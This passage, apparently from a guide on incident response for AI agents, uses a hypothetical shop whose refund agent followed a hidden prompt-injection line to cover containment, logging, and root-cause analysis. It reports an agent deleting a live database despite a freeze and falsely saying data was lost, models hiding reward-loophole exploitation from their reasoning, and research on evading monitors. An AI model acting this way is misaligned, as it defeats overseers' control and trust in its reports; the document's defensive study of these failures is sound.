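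Revoking the token is the only measure in the table that stops the thief. How much this disrupts the shop depends on what else uses the token. If the staff's own refund screen shares it, the shop can't pay refunds by hand either. Saul finds that companies often cannot say which part of the business would stop if they revoked a given credential. He recommends giving each credential in the company's catalogue a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it.

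A complete network block also cuts the agent off from the AI company that runs its model, so it effectively shuts the agent down. The October practices suggest a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway for all traffic, according to the National Law Review. With such a gateway, the shop could close only the route to the payment system.

Rolling back a model or prompt helps only if a recent change caused the fault, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In the shop's case, an earlier version would probably follow the instructions in the white text too. The shop can restore an old prompt in minutes, but Saul notes that rolling back a model can break services built around the newer one.

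The October practices also call for pausing similar agents and checking them for the same failure. Agents count as similar if they share a possible cause, such as a model version, a prompt, a source of documents or a token. The copy of the harness that the shop started for the weekend rush shares all of these.

Shutting down the whole service is the most disruptive measure, and it doesn't stop the thief from sending requests. Revoking the token and disabling the refund tool together cover all three cases and leave order look-up running. The shop's playbook therefore starts with these two measures instead of trying the mildest one first and escalating.

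Saul reports that many companies improvise containment, and that this sometimes does more damage than the attacker. He proposes a decision tree for each component, prepared in advance by responders, engineers and business owners. It lists the options, how each would harm the business, what would happen if nobody acted, and who may accept those consequences. The shop might let the engineer on call disable the refund tool without approval but require the head of customer service to agree before anyone shuts down the service.

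The October practices go further and recommend shutting down affected runs automatically. This is reasonable when the pause affects one customer, but alerts should not automatically close the whole service. At the large company with 1,000 false alerts a day, that would keep the service down almost constantly.

### Copying the evidence before shutdown

Restarting is often the quickest way to stop a faulty program, but restarting an agent can destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The context of an open conversation may exist only in the harness's working memory. If so, once the harness stops, nobody can see exactly what the model read before, say, issuing a refund. Running the case again may not reproduce the behaviour.

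Some containment measures destroy evidence. For an agent with memory, CoSAI suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. At the shop, this could delete the only full copy of the hidden instruction. CoSAI therefore tells responders to make forensic copies first and to document every containment step.

A restart may also leave the cause in place. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists where each kind of attack can persist. A malicious prompt may last only for the session, in which case a restart removes it. But a restart doesn't remove text planted in the agent's memory or its document search index, or a token with too broad a scope. If the model had saved a note that "returns are no longer required", a restarted agent would read it and keep paying.

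CoSAI's advice to copy first seems to conflict with Microsoft's advice to contain first. A pause resolves most of this conflict, because a suspended agent takes no further actions and its memory stays intact. The shop could work in this order:

1. Suspend every run between two steps. At the same moment, a second person revokes the payments token, since a thief doesn't need the agent.
2. Copy whatever would vanish on shutdown: the context of each open run, the tool calls waiting to go out and the harness's working memory.
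3. Copy whatever the repair might change: the system prompt, saved notes, retrieved documents, harness code and settings, the model's dated identifier and the log of rejected calls.
4. Store the copies where the agent can't write and few people can read, because they contain customers' data and possibly live tokens.
5. Shut down the processes, including spare copies and anything that restarts them automatically.

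Someone should write down the time of each step in the response. Otherwise an investigator may later mistake the effects of those steps for part of the incident.

An AI developer has more to preserve. The October practices list model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the environments the agents ran in and their network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. The shop doesn't have the weights, so it can only record the model's identifier and ask the AI company to keep its own records.

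Harm in progress overrides this order when only a shutdown will stop it. Suppose the harness has no pause switch, the token can't be revoked quickly, and the agent is paying out $150 every 30 seconds. Taking five minutes to copy the evidence first would allow ten more refunds, or $1,500, some of which the shop might recover. The shop could reasonably decide that the evidence is worth the money. If the agent were deleting order records or emailing customers' addresses to strangers, the engineer should cut the power at once, because the harm can't be undone and falls partly on other people.

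Shutting an agent down suddenly is an easier choice if the harness already sends each step of the trace to a separate server as it happens, because the shutdown then loses only the last step or so.

### Why a revoked token may keep working

The first step in that order assumes that revocation takes effect immediately, but often it doesn't. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to other systems, a program can hold two kinds of token. The *refresh token* is long-lived and is used only to obtain *access tokens*, which the program attaches to its requests and which often last about an hour. Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning that the payment system can check the identity provider's signature and the expiry time without contacting anyone. This saves a query on each request, but the payment system will keep accepting an access token until it expires, even if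 the identity provider has revoked it.

Suppose the harness obtains a 60-minute access token at noon and the shop revokes the refresh token at 12.05. The harness can't get another access token, but the one it has remains valid for 55 minutes. An agent that makes two calls a second can still make 2 × 60 × 55 = 6,600 calls in that time.

| Remedy | Calls still possible at two a second | Cost |
|---|---|---|
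| None; wait for expiry | 6,600 | None until an incident |
| Access tokens that last five minutes | At most 600 | Twelve times as many renewals; the agent soon stops if the identity provider fails |
| The payment system queries the identity provider on every request | Almost none | A delay on each request; no payments if the identity provider fails |
| The same, with each answer reused for 30 seconds | At most 60 | A smaller delay |
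| The identity provider sends out a list of revoked tokens | Those made before the list arrives | The payment system has to support such lists |
| The identity provider replaces its signing key | Those made before the payment system rejects the old key | Every other token signed with that key fails too |

In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder recommends giving every agent short-lived, revocable credentials. According to ExecutiveGov, the October practices refer readers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

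A refund limit in the payment system would also help. If the system accepted no more than ten refunds per token in any 60 minutes, the 6,600 possible calls could produce at most ten payments. The shop can't add these features to another company's system during an incident, so it should ask the payment company beforehand which ones it supports. After any revocation, an engineer should send a harmless request with the old token to check that the payment system rejects it.

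### CISA's leaked keys

People can cause much longer delays than token design can. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had to contain a leak of its own credentials. The agency faced the same task as the shop whose token was stolen, although the case did not involve an AI agent.

A contractor had copied internal files to a personal, public page on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the files had been public for almost six months when its reporter alerted the agency on Friday 15 May. They included administrator credentials for three servers in Amazon's US government cloud and passwords for dozens of internal systems. Nine automated warnings from the security firm GitGuardian had gone unanswered.

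CISA writes that it acted "within moments". It took the public page offline but saved a copy for later analysis, took its development environment offline, reset the associated credentials and removed the contractor's access. KrebsOnSecurity reports that more than 48 hours passed before the agency had invalidated the Amazon keys and many of the other secrets. Both accounts can be true if CISA took the easy steps first. CISA concedes that replacing its keys took longer than it had expected, which it attributes to the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners.

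To replace a key without interrupting work, a team must issue a new key, install it in every program that uses the old one, and only then cancel the old one. A team that doesn't know which programs use the key must either find them first or cancel the key and see what breaks. At two calls a second, someone with a working key could make 345,600 calls in 48 hours, about 52 times as many as in the token example.

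CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments and that no customer or mission data was exposed. Replacing the credentials slowly therefore did no known harm, but responders could not have counted on that on the first day.

CISA's playbook for cybersecurity incidents didn't cover GitHub or cloud services, so the agency had to write one that did during the early stages of the response. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that CISA lost time as a result. A company could easily make the same mistake with a playbook that covers stolen staff passwords but not the tokens its AI agents use.

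CISA eventually replaced all credentials in every environment where the contractor had been an administrator, including credentials that hadn't leaked. This was sensible because the contractor's access extended beyond the files on the public page. The development environment came back online only after the agency had completed its corrective actions.

### Containment inside the agent's loop

If people need hours to act, software could do some of the containment. Xiao, Sun and Chen built a system, described in *AIR* (2026), that adds detection, containment and recovery to the agent's own loop. A developer writes each rule in three parts. The *trigger* names a tool, the *check* describes an incident in ordinary language, and the *remediate* part contains the agent's instructions for responding.

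In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The call used the tool named in a rule's trigger, so the agent evaluates that rule's check against the computer's state and the agent's recent context, and the check matches. The agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task. It then writes a rule that blocks any later plan to copy files from system directories into user folders.

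Xiao and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They wrote the rules by hand from the risk categories in each test set and judged the outcomes themselves. The table shows their results summed across categories.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and restored | New rule would block a repeat |
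|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 judged reversible | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

When Xiao and colleagues removed the remediation part of the written instructions and let the agent decide what to do, its success rate in the simulated home fell from 92% to 81%, and its responses took almost 30% longer. (The 92% comes from this comparison and is slightly below the main result.) This supports preparing containment steps in advance, even when a capable model will carry them out.

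AIR was also quick, taking about 17 seconds to check and respond for the code agent and 38 for the browser agent. But it checks for an incident only after the tool call has finished. Of the code agent's 567 incidents, 445 were in categories that the researchers treated as irreversible, such as deleting files or posting them online. For those, AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. A refund is also hard to reverse once it has reached a customer's bank account, so the shop would do better to run the check before the payment.

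Rules written by GPT-5 itself did less well, detecting 85% of the code agent's incidents and 89% of the browser agent's. Some were too narrow, for example mentioning only a metal fork in a microwave, and others gave impossible instructions, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR raised no false alarms in tests on 85 harmless tasks in the home and the browser. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. At 100,000 runs a day, that rate would wrongly end 3,500 tasks a day. Harmless tasks also took 40% to 44% longer with AIR running. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the delay with quick preliminary filters or a smaller model working in parallel.

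A more basic limit of AIR is that the agent checks and corrects itself, so an injected instruction that misleads the agent could also mislead its check. A separate monitor could be misled in the same way. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and propose passing uncertain cases to a person. AIR also can't stop the thief, because the thief never used the agent.

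AIR's remediation can also destroy evidence. In another example, the rule for a phishing email has the agent delete the message, which an investigator would want to read. A team using such rules should have the harness save a copy first.

### Conditions for restart

The October practices treat recovery as a separate stage, and the National Law Review lists what operators should do before agents resume work. Operators first rebuild from verified baselines, which are trusted copies of the model weights, harness code, software images and tool settings. These copies must predate the start of the incident, which may be much earlier than its discovery. After a delay as long as the one in the Philadelphia case, a backup from the week before discovery could still contain the fault that caused the incident. The shop should also replace the alias "latest" with a dated identifier, so that it runs the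 same version it tested, and remove any notes the agent saved during the incident.

Next, operators confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown switches all work. The shop can test these with a drill in which an engineer sends a fake refund that should set off the alert, then presses the shutdown switch and measures how long it takes for the agent's last call to go through. Dehghantanha proposes time to contain as a security metric for agents, and this drill would give the shop its own figure.

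Operators also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If a control is ordinary code, the shop doesn't need to run the model for this test. It can feed the recorded refund calls into the new harness and see which ones get through:

- All eleven refunds from the hidden instruction should fail, because the new harness requires a recorded return or damage report.
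- The second $170 refund should fail, because the order's total would pass the $200 cap.
- The thief's $4,000 request should fail in the payment company's test system, because the new token has a lower limit.

The shop should run last month's legitimate refunds through the same checks to confirm that the new harness still pays them. A change to the prompt or model needs many more trials, because one clean replay is weak evidence that the change works.

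If the incident happened during training, the October practices also ask developers to recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. For example, penalising the model every time a monitor raises an alarm may teach it to avoid triggering the alarm while continuing the behaviour.

Finally, someone with authority has to accept the remaining risk. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want training, evaluations and deployments to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The practices also include recording the decision and the remaining risk. This matters most when the cause is still uncertain. Microsoft warns that an investigation of an AI incident may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. It advises teams not to wait for certainty, and to keep monitoring the system after each stage of the fix.

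CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with approval at the important ones. At the shop, every refund could require staff approval for the first week. The agent could then pay refunds of up to $50 on its own, and later return to the $200 cap. The signed record would include the dates of these phases, the causes the team has not ruled out, and the number of unexplained refunds at which the engineer on call must switch the tool off again without asking anyone first.

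## Reconstructing what the agent did

The kitchen shop has now stopped the refunds and copied whatever would have vanished on shutdown. Its staff can start working out what happened, but only from records that the shop was already keeping. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak, who handles complex cases at the security company LevelBlue, says her team has many times asked a client for logs, only to hear three days later that the client can't find them or never stored them. She is discussing AI tools that employees use without their company's approval, but a company can make the same mistake with an agent it built.

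### What to store at each step

Investigators can't reconstruct an agent's run from its code alone. By the time they look, the alias "latest" may point to a different model version, and someone may have edited the returns policy. The harness builds a new context at each step and then discards it. It therefore has to store the model version, the policy text and each step's context while the agent is running.

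The table shows a record for the step that led to the first of the eleven refunds caused by the hidden instruction in a return form. For each field, the last column gives a question that investigators could not answer if the field were empty.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place in the run | 3 March, 10:42:07 UTC; run 8841, step 3; harness version 2.6 | Which event came first, and which payment belongs to which call |
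| Model | Requested: "latest"; answered by: version of 10 February | Whether the alias had moved to a new version before the refunds began |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 (how random the choice of words is); no fixed seed | Whether a changed setting made unusual output more likely |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text | Whether an edit had removed or weakened the rule on returns |
| Full context | The complete text that the model received, in order | Whether the hidden line reached the model at all |
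| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, revision 9; the return form as the customer sent it | Whether the false rule came from the shop's policy or the customer's form |
| Memory | No saved notes before or after the step | Whether an instruction from an earlier conversation was still at work |
| Tool definitions | The descriptions of all four tools, as the model received them | Whether a misleading description led to the call |
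| Tool calls and results | Refund of $85 on order 5127; accepted as payment 3306; no rejected calls | Whether the money moved, and whether the harness had blocked an earlier attempt |
| Credential | Payments token, identifier ending 7f2c | Whether this agent's token made the payment, and which token to revoke |
| Acting for | Customer account 20418, through the email inbox | Whether the person asking had any right to a refund on this order |

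The credential field contains an identifier and never the token itself, because the thief found her copy of the token in a log file. The last field is harder to fill in when one agent hands work to another, because the second agent's record may list only the first agent.

Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they have no effect outside the harness. Without the rejected $340 request, the record of the split refund shows two ordinary payments. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices published in October 2026 include preserving rejected actions and tool calls for the investigation.

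The organization also needs the complete text that the model received to classify the event. A control incident requires "uninstructed" actions, and nobody can show that an instruction was absent without that text. NIST, NSA and CISA separately advise operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any restrictions. Investigators can then compare the agent's actions with those instructions.

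The harness should store tool results even when the shop could look up the same data later. By the time anyone investigates, the customer may have sent the goods back, and the order database will show a return that had not happened when the agent paid. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, along with any errors and how the agent gained access.

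Storing the full context at every step wastes space because each context repeats most of the one before. Suppose a run starts with 3,000 words, adds 500 at each step and lasts 20 steps. Storing every context in full takes 155,000 words, while storing only the opening text and the additions takes 12,500. But many harnesses shorten or summarise old messages when the context gets too long, and an investigator working from the additions alone would then rebuild a context that the model never received. The harness should therefore log each of these changes too. It can also store a *hash* of each full context, which is a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. An investigator can then check a rebuilt context by comparing its hash with the stored one.

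### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The shop can use the format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and structures for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the *span*, which describes one operation with a start and an end, such as a call to the model or a tool. Spans can be nested, so a whole run forms a tree. The conventions for generative AI have separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered, so the shop can tell which model answered when the harness requested an alias like "latest".

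OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 so that it could revise them independently, and that repository still had no official release on 21 August. Wang recommends adopting the conventions but keeping track of the version.

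Greptime (2026), a database company, lists what each release added. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. Logs from an agent with an older logging library may therefore lack several fields in the table above.

Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the AI company that supplies the model. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging tools to keep their current version as the default and let users opt in to the newest one. If the shop's main harness uses the new name and the copy it started for the weekend rush uses the old one, a search for either name will find only one harness's runs. Each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

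Even the newest version still has two gaps. Recording the text of messages, system prompts and tool arguments is optional because it can be long and sensitive, so a default installation may record that a model call took four seconds but not the model's input. None of the changes Greptime lists up to version 1.41 concerns credentials or the person the agent acts for, so the shop will probably have to add those fields itself.

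MeriTalk reports that the US standards agency NIST is considering updating SP 800-92, its guide to log management, to cover events in a model's life cycle, forensic evidence and the origin of data. Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Protecting the record from changes

According to the National Law Review's summary, the October practices call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning text. The simplest protection is to let the harness add records to a separate server but not change or delete them.

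A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. Each record's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the previous record:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>n</sub> is the *n*th record and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole server could still recompute all of them, so the shop can send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. That person could then secretly change only the records made since the last hash was sent.

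The chain doesn't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. Investigators have to compare the harness's records with logs from other systems, whose clocks must agree with the harness's clock. If the payment system's clock is 40 seconds behind, a refund will appear to precede the call that caused it. An engineer can measure the difference with a test payment that both systems log.

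### Privacy and retention limits

A complete record of the refund agent's activity contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and sometimes details they didn't mean to reveal. Investigators would prefer to keep everything for as long as possible, but the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases delete it on request.

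Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can buy things through a user's account. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing a business customer's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules. The false Philadelphia tip went undetected for 72 days. If the shop took that long to notice a bad refund and relied on an AI company with a 30-day limit, the company's copy would have been gone for 42 days. Some customers have agreements that the AI company will store nothing, so they depend entirely on their own logs.

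The shop could split each record in two, keeping the full text for 90 days and the identifiers, times, amounts and hashes for at least a year. An alert would stop the full text of the affected runs from being deleted. The shop would then hold much less personal data, but later investigations would have less evidence. If the shop discovered the eleven refunds after six months, it could still see that they were issued without a return, which model version was running and which token was used to issue them. It would no longer have the white text unless the customer's email was still in the inbox.

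Sharing the evidence raises the same problem. The October practices call for organisations to give timelines and transcripts to affected parties' responders, according to lawyers writing in the National Law Review. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting activity logs in incident reports and letting investigators request fuller versions. The lawyers advise companies to reconcile the practices with their retention schedules, litigation holds and privacy duties before an incident. They also note that the practices do not mention legal privilege, and suggest that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate so that the findings stay privileged.

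### Matching records to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds and list the records that would help test each. They call the harness *scaffolding*.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main records that test it | Question about the hidden instruction |
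|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, logs of the scaffolding, documentation, change logs | Did the harness pass on the hidden text without filtering or marking it? |
| Contextual factors | Definition of the task, tools, information | User prompts, outside content, tool versions, permissions, states and errors | What did the form contain, and could the tool pay without a recorded return? |
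| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action | Reasoning text, responses and actions | Does the model's output mention the missing return, or pass over it? |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in the agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. They regard these errors as the last step in a causal chain, resulting from system and contextual factors. An investigator who stops at "the model misunderstood the form" has therefore described the failure without finding anything the shop can correct.

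The framework sorts causes into categories such as system factors and contextual factors, rather than into model, prompt and credential. The system prompt is a system factor and a customer's message is a contextual one, although both reach the model as text. An access token with too broad a scope belongs under tools, among the contextual factors, even if the shop's engineers created it. Ezell and colleagues accept that the boundaries can be unclear and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy.

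A case study by Ezell and colleagues shows how much an investigation can depend on private records. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed activity logs, reasoning text and the change log for Microsoft's defences to settle this.

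The framework works well as a checklist of what to collect. It is less certain that it leads to consistent diagnoses, because Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators with the same records would reach the same answer.

### The agent's own explanation

An agent asked afterwards why it paid the refund generates new text from whatever is in its context at that point, so its answer can't replace this reconstruction. If the harness has opened a fresh conversation, the model may have no record of the refund at all. If the "latest" alias has since moved to a different model version, that version will be explaining what the old one did.

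In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Lemkin questioned the agent and published screenshots of its replies. It admitted the deletion, said it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results, and told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

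The three statements need different checks. The state of the database confirmed the deletion, and a single recovery attempt disproved the claim that the data was lost. The claim that the agent "panicked" can't be checked against any log and doesn't identify anything to repair. The agent's explanation left out that it had permission to alter live data while the freeze existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that address this condition, including automatic separation of development and live databases.

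The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not evidence. At the shop, an engineer can check a claim that the goods came back against the warehouse's returns log, and a claim that the policy changed against the document's revision history. Under the October practices, people should verify important facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them, according to the National Law Review. A model from the same family might accept the same mistaken account.

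Text that a model writes before it acts, often called its *chain of thought*, is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because it can influence the action. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests. But the text can omit what led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert preferred one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole earned a high score.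 The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

If the reasoning text doesn't mention a hidden line, that is therefore only weak evidence that the line had no effect. Suppose the shop's engineers start with a 50% probability that the hidden line caused a refund. Suppose also that the model's reasoning mentions such a line in 25% of the cases where it matters and never otherwise. If the text doesn't mention the line, the probability falls only to 43% (0.375 / 0.875). An explicit mention is much more informative, especially if the next tool call matches it.

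These rates come from tests of early 2025 models on questions they could answer without writing out the steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied harder tasks and found that models had difficulty hiding a task from a monitor when they needed written reasoning to complete it. Reasoning text may therefore be more reliable for a long, complicated plan than for a single refund. It may become less reliable if developers penalise models for what they write in it. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

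### Finding the decisive step

With a verified record, investigators can look for the point where the run went wrong. This is slow when a run has three hundred steps, so researchers have tried to automate it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who and When and a definition of the decisive step, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, restate formally. Let σ be the trace of a run, with *f*(σ) = 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let *g*(σ, *i*) be the run that results when someone replaces step *i* with a correct one. Step *i* is decisive if

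*f*(σ) = 0 and *f*(*g*(σ, *i*)) = 1.

If several steps qualify as decisive, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the hidden instruction case, the order look-up shows that nothing was returned, and the model then issues a refund call. Replacing that call with a refusal would have prevented the payment, so the call is the decisive step. In the split refund case, the decisive step is the first call for $170, which looks harmless unless it is read alongside the earlier rejection of $340.

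The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues asked language models to identify both in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half they judged likely to contain the error. Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, and judging one step at a time worked best for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

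*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model must give both the location and the type of the errors in an agent's trace. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or repaired software.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) reused the Who and When logs with a more structured prompt. The model has to infer the hidden reasons for a failure, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the run would then have succeeded.

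Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, a system that combines a language model with checks written as code. At the shop, AgentRx would work as follows:

1. It converts the logs into one common format.
2. It generates checks from the tool definitions and the shop's policies, for example that a refund needs a recorded return or damage report.
3. It goes through the run step by step and applies each check only where it is relevant, in this case where the agent calls the refund tool. It logs every violation with the evidence for it.
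4. A language model reads this log and names the first error from which the run could not recover, along with one of nine types of failure.

Microsoft tested AgentRx on 115 failed runs that people had annotated. In these runs, agents had been doing customer-service tasks, handling real faults in computer systems, or doing open-ended work with websites and files.

| Work | What the system had to find | Result |
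|---|---|---|
| Who and When | The responsible agent; the decisive step | At best 53.5%; 14.2% |
| TRAIL | Location and type of errors | At best 11%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *Abduct, Act, Predict*, on Who and When | The decisive step | 47.5% on automatically generated systems, 29.3% on hand-built ones |
| AgentRx | The first unrecoverable step | 23.6 percentage points better than prompting a model |

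The tests use different material and different scores, so the rows do not form a ranking. They do show that the early methods were unreliable. With a method that is 14.2% accurate, an investigator who went straight to the step the model named would look in the wrong place about six times in seven. The later methods are much better, but even one that is 47.5% accurate is wrong more often than right. Microsoft also reports a gain of 22.9% in naming the type of failure, but its announcement gives only the improvements, not the final accuracy. A rise from 20% to 43.6% would leave most answers wrong, while a rise from 60% to 83.6% would leave about one in six wrong. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

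AgentRx's log of violations is probably the most useful output for now, because a person can check each entry against the trace. An engineer can start with the steps in the log, then read the steps before and after them.

### Why the first wrong step is not the root cause

The decisive step shows where a correction would have saved the run, but several correctable conditions may lie behind it. Behind the first of the eleven refunds, the shop's engineers might list these:

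- The harness passed white text from a customer's form to the model.
- The system prompt did not say that customers' documents can't change the returns policy.
- The refund tool paid without checking for a recorded return.
- The current model version may follow such text more often than the previous one did.

Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the payment. The trace shows that the refund call was wrong, but not which conditions were necessary for it to happen.

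AgentRx's nine categories have the same limitation. They include ignoring a required step, inventing information and misreading a tool's output, but none covers an instruction planted by an attacker or a credential with too wide a scope. The system might label the refund a misunderstanding of the user's goal. That could describe the step fairly, but a team that relied on the label might rewrite the prompt and leave the refund tool as it was.

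Wang and colleagues consider the Who and When definition too narrow for a different reason. The prompt can contain a fault before the run begins, and a run can finish its task despite a fault. All eleven refund calls succeeded, so a test that checks only whether the agent completed its task would find no failure. The shop has to define success as completing the task without any unauthorised action.

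The thief's $4,000 refund has no decisive step, so the team should match the harmful payment to a call in a trace before looking for a decisive step. Otherwise an investigator might mistake an unrelated oddity for one.

To mark a step as decisive under this definition, annotators must also predict that the run would have succeeded with a different step, and normally nobody has rerun it to check. Each condition on the engineers' list is likewise untested until someone replays the case with that condition changed.

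## Testing a suspected cause by replay

To test a condition on the engineers' list, someone has to replay the recorded case many times with and without that condition and compare how often the bad refund occurs.

### What counts as a cause

Because an agent's output varies between runs, a factor is a *cause* of a behaviour if changing that factor alone, with everything else as it was in the incident, changes how often the behaviour occurs. If *B* is the behaviour, *x* the factor's value during the incident and *x*′ some other value, the factor *X* is a cause when

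*P*(*B* | do(*X* = *x*′)) ≠ *P*(*B* | do(*X* = *x*)).

The word "do" means that someone sets the factor deliberately instead of reading it from the logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example of how logs alone can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through online service responses, but so did the attacks in 84.6% of the test tasks the paper could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects the makeup of the collection and is little evidence that service responses are especially dangerous.

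Several factors can meet this definition in the same incident. The *trigger* is the event that set off the behaviour in this run, such as the return form with its line of white text. An *enabling condition* was already present and allowed the trigger to have its effect, such as the refund tool's failure to check for a recorded return or the valid payments token. Removing any of the three in a replay stops the refunds.

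Replay can't identify the root cause by itself, because a root cause must also be something the shop can correct. The shop can't prevent strangers from sending it forms, and it can't remove the agent's payments token without stopping the agent from paying anyone. But it can make the refund tool check for a return, so the missing check is a root cause.

The same test helps show whether an action was "uninstructed", which NIST, NSA and CISA require for it to count as a control incident. If the agent pays the refunds just as often after the engineers delete the white text, the text probably did not direct the agent to pay them.

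### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose a fault causes a bad refund in 12% of runs. An engineer restores last month's prompt, reruns the case once and sees a correct answer. She would have had an 88% chance of that result without changing anything. If the rerun produces a bad refund, she learns that it can happen with the old prompt too, but not whether it happens less often.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents recover without help. They collected 62 runs in which small models had failed tasks in a simulated online shop, using only tasks that the same model failed in at least two of three attempts. They then restarted each run from a random step, repeated the agent's own action at that step, and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a useless correction tested once on each of these runs would have appeared to work in more than a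 quarter of them.

Replays that succeed by chance are a problem for methods that need only one success. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If three useless replacements each had an independent 27.7% chance of success, the method would wrongly identify the step as responsible 62% of the time (1 − 0.723^3).

### Why output varies at temperature zero

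Software normally picks each token (a word or part of one) in a model's text by a weighted random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so the output is repeatable if the generator's state, the model, the context, the drawing method and the arithmetic all stay the same. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one. The same request should then always get the same answer, but on shared servers it often doesn't.

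The reason is that computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two tokens whose probabilities are almost equal.

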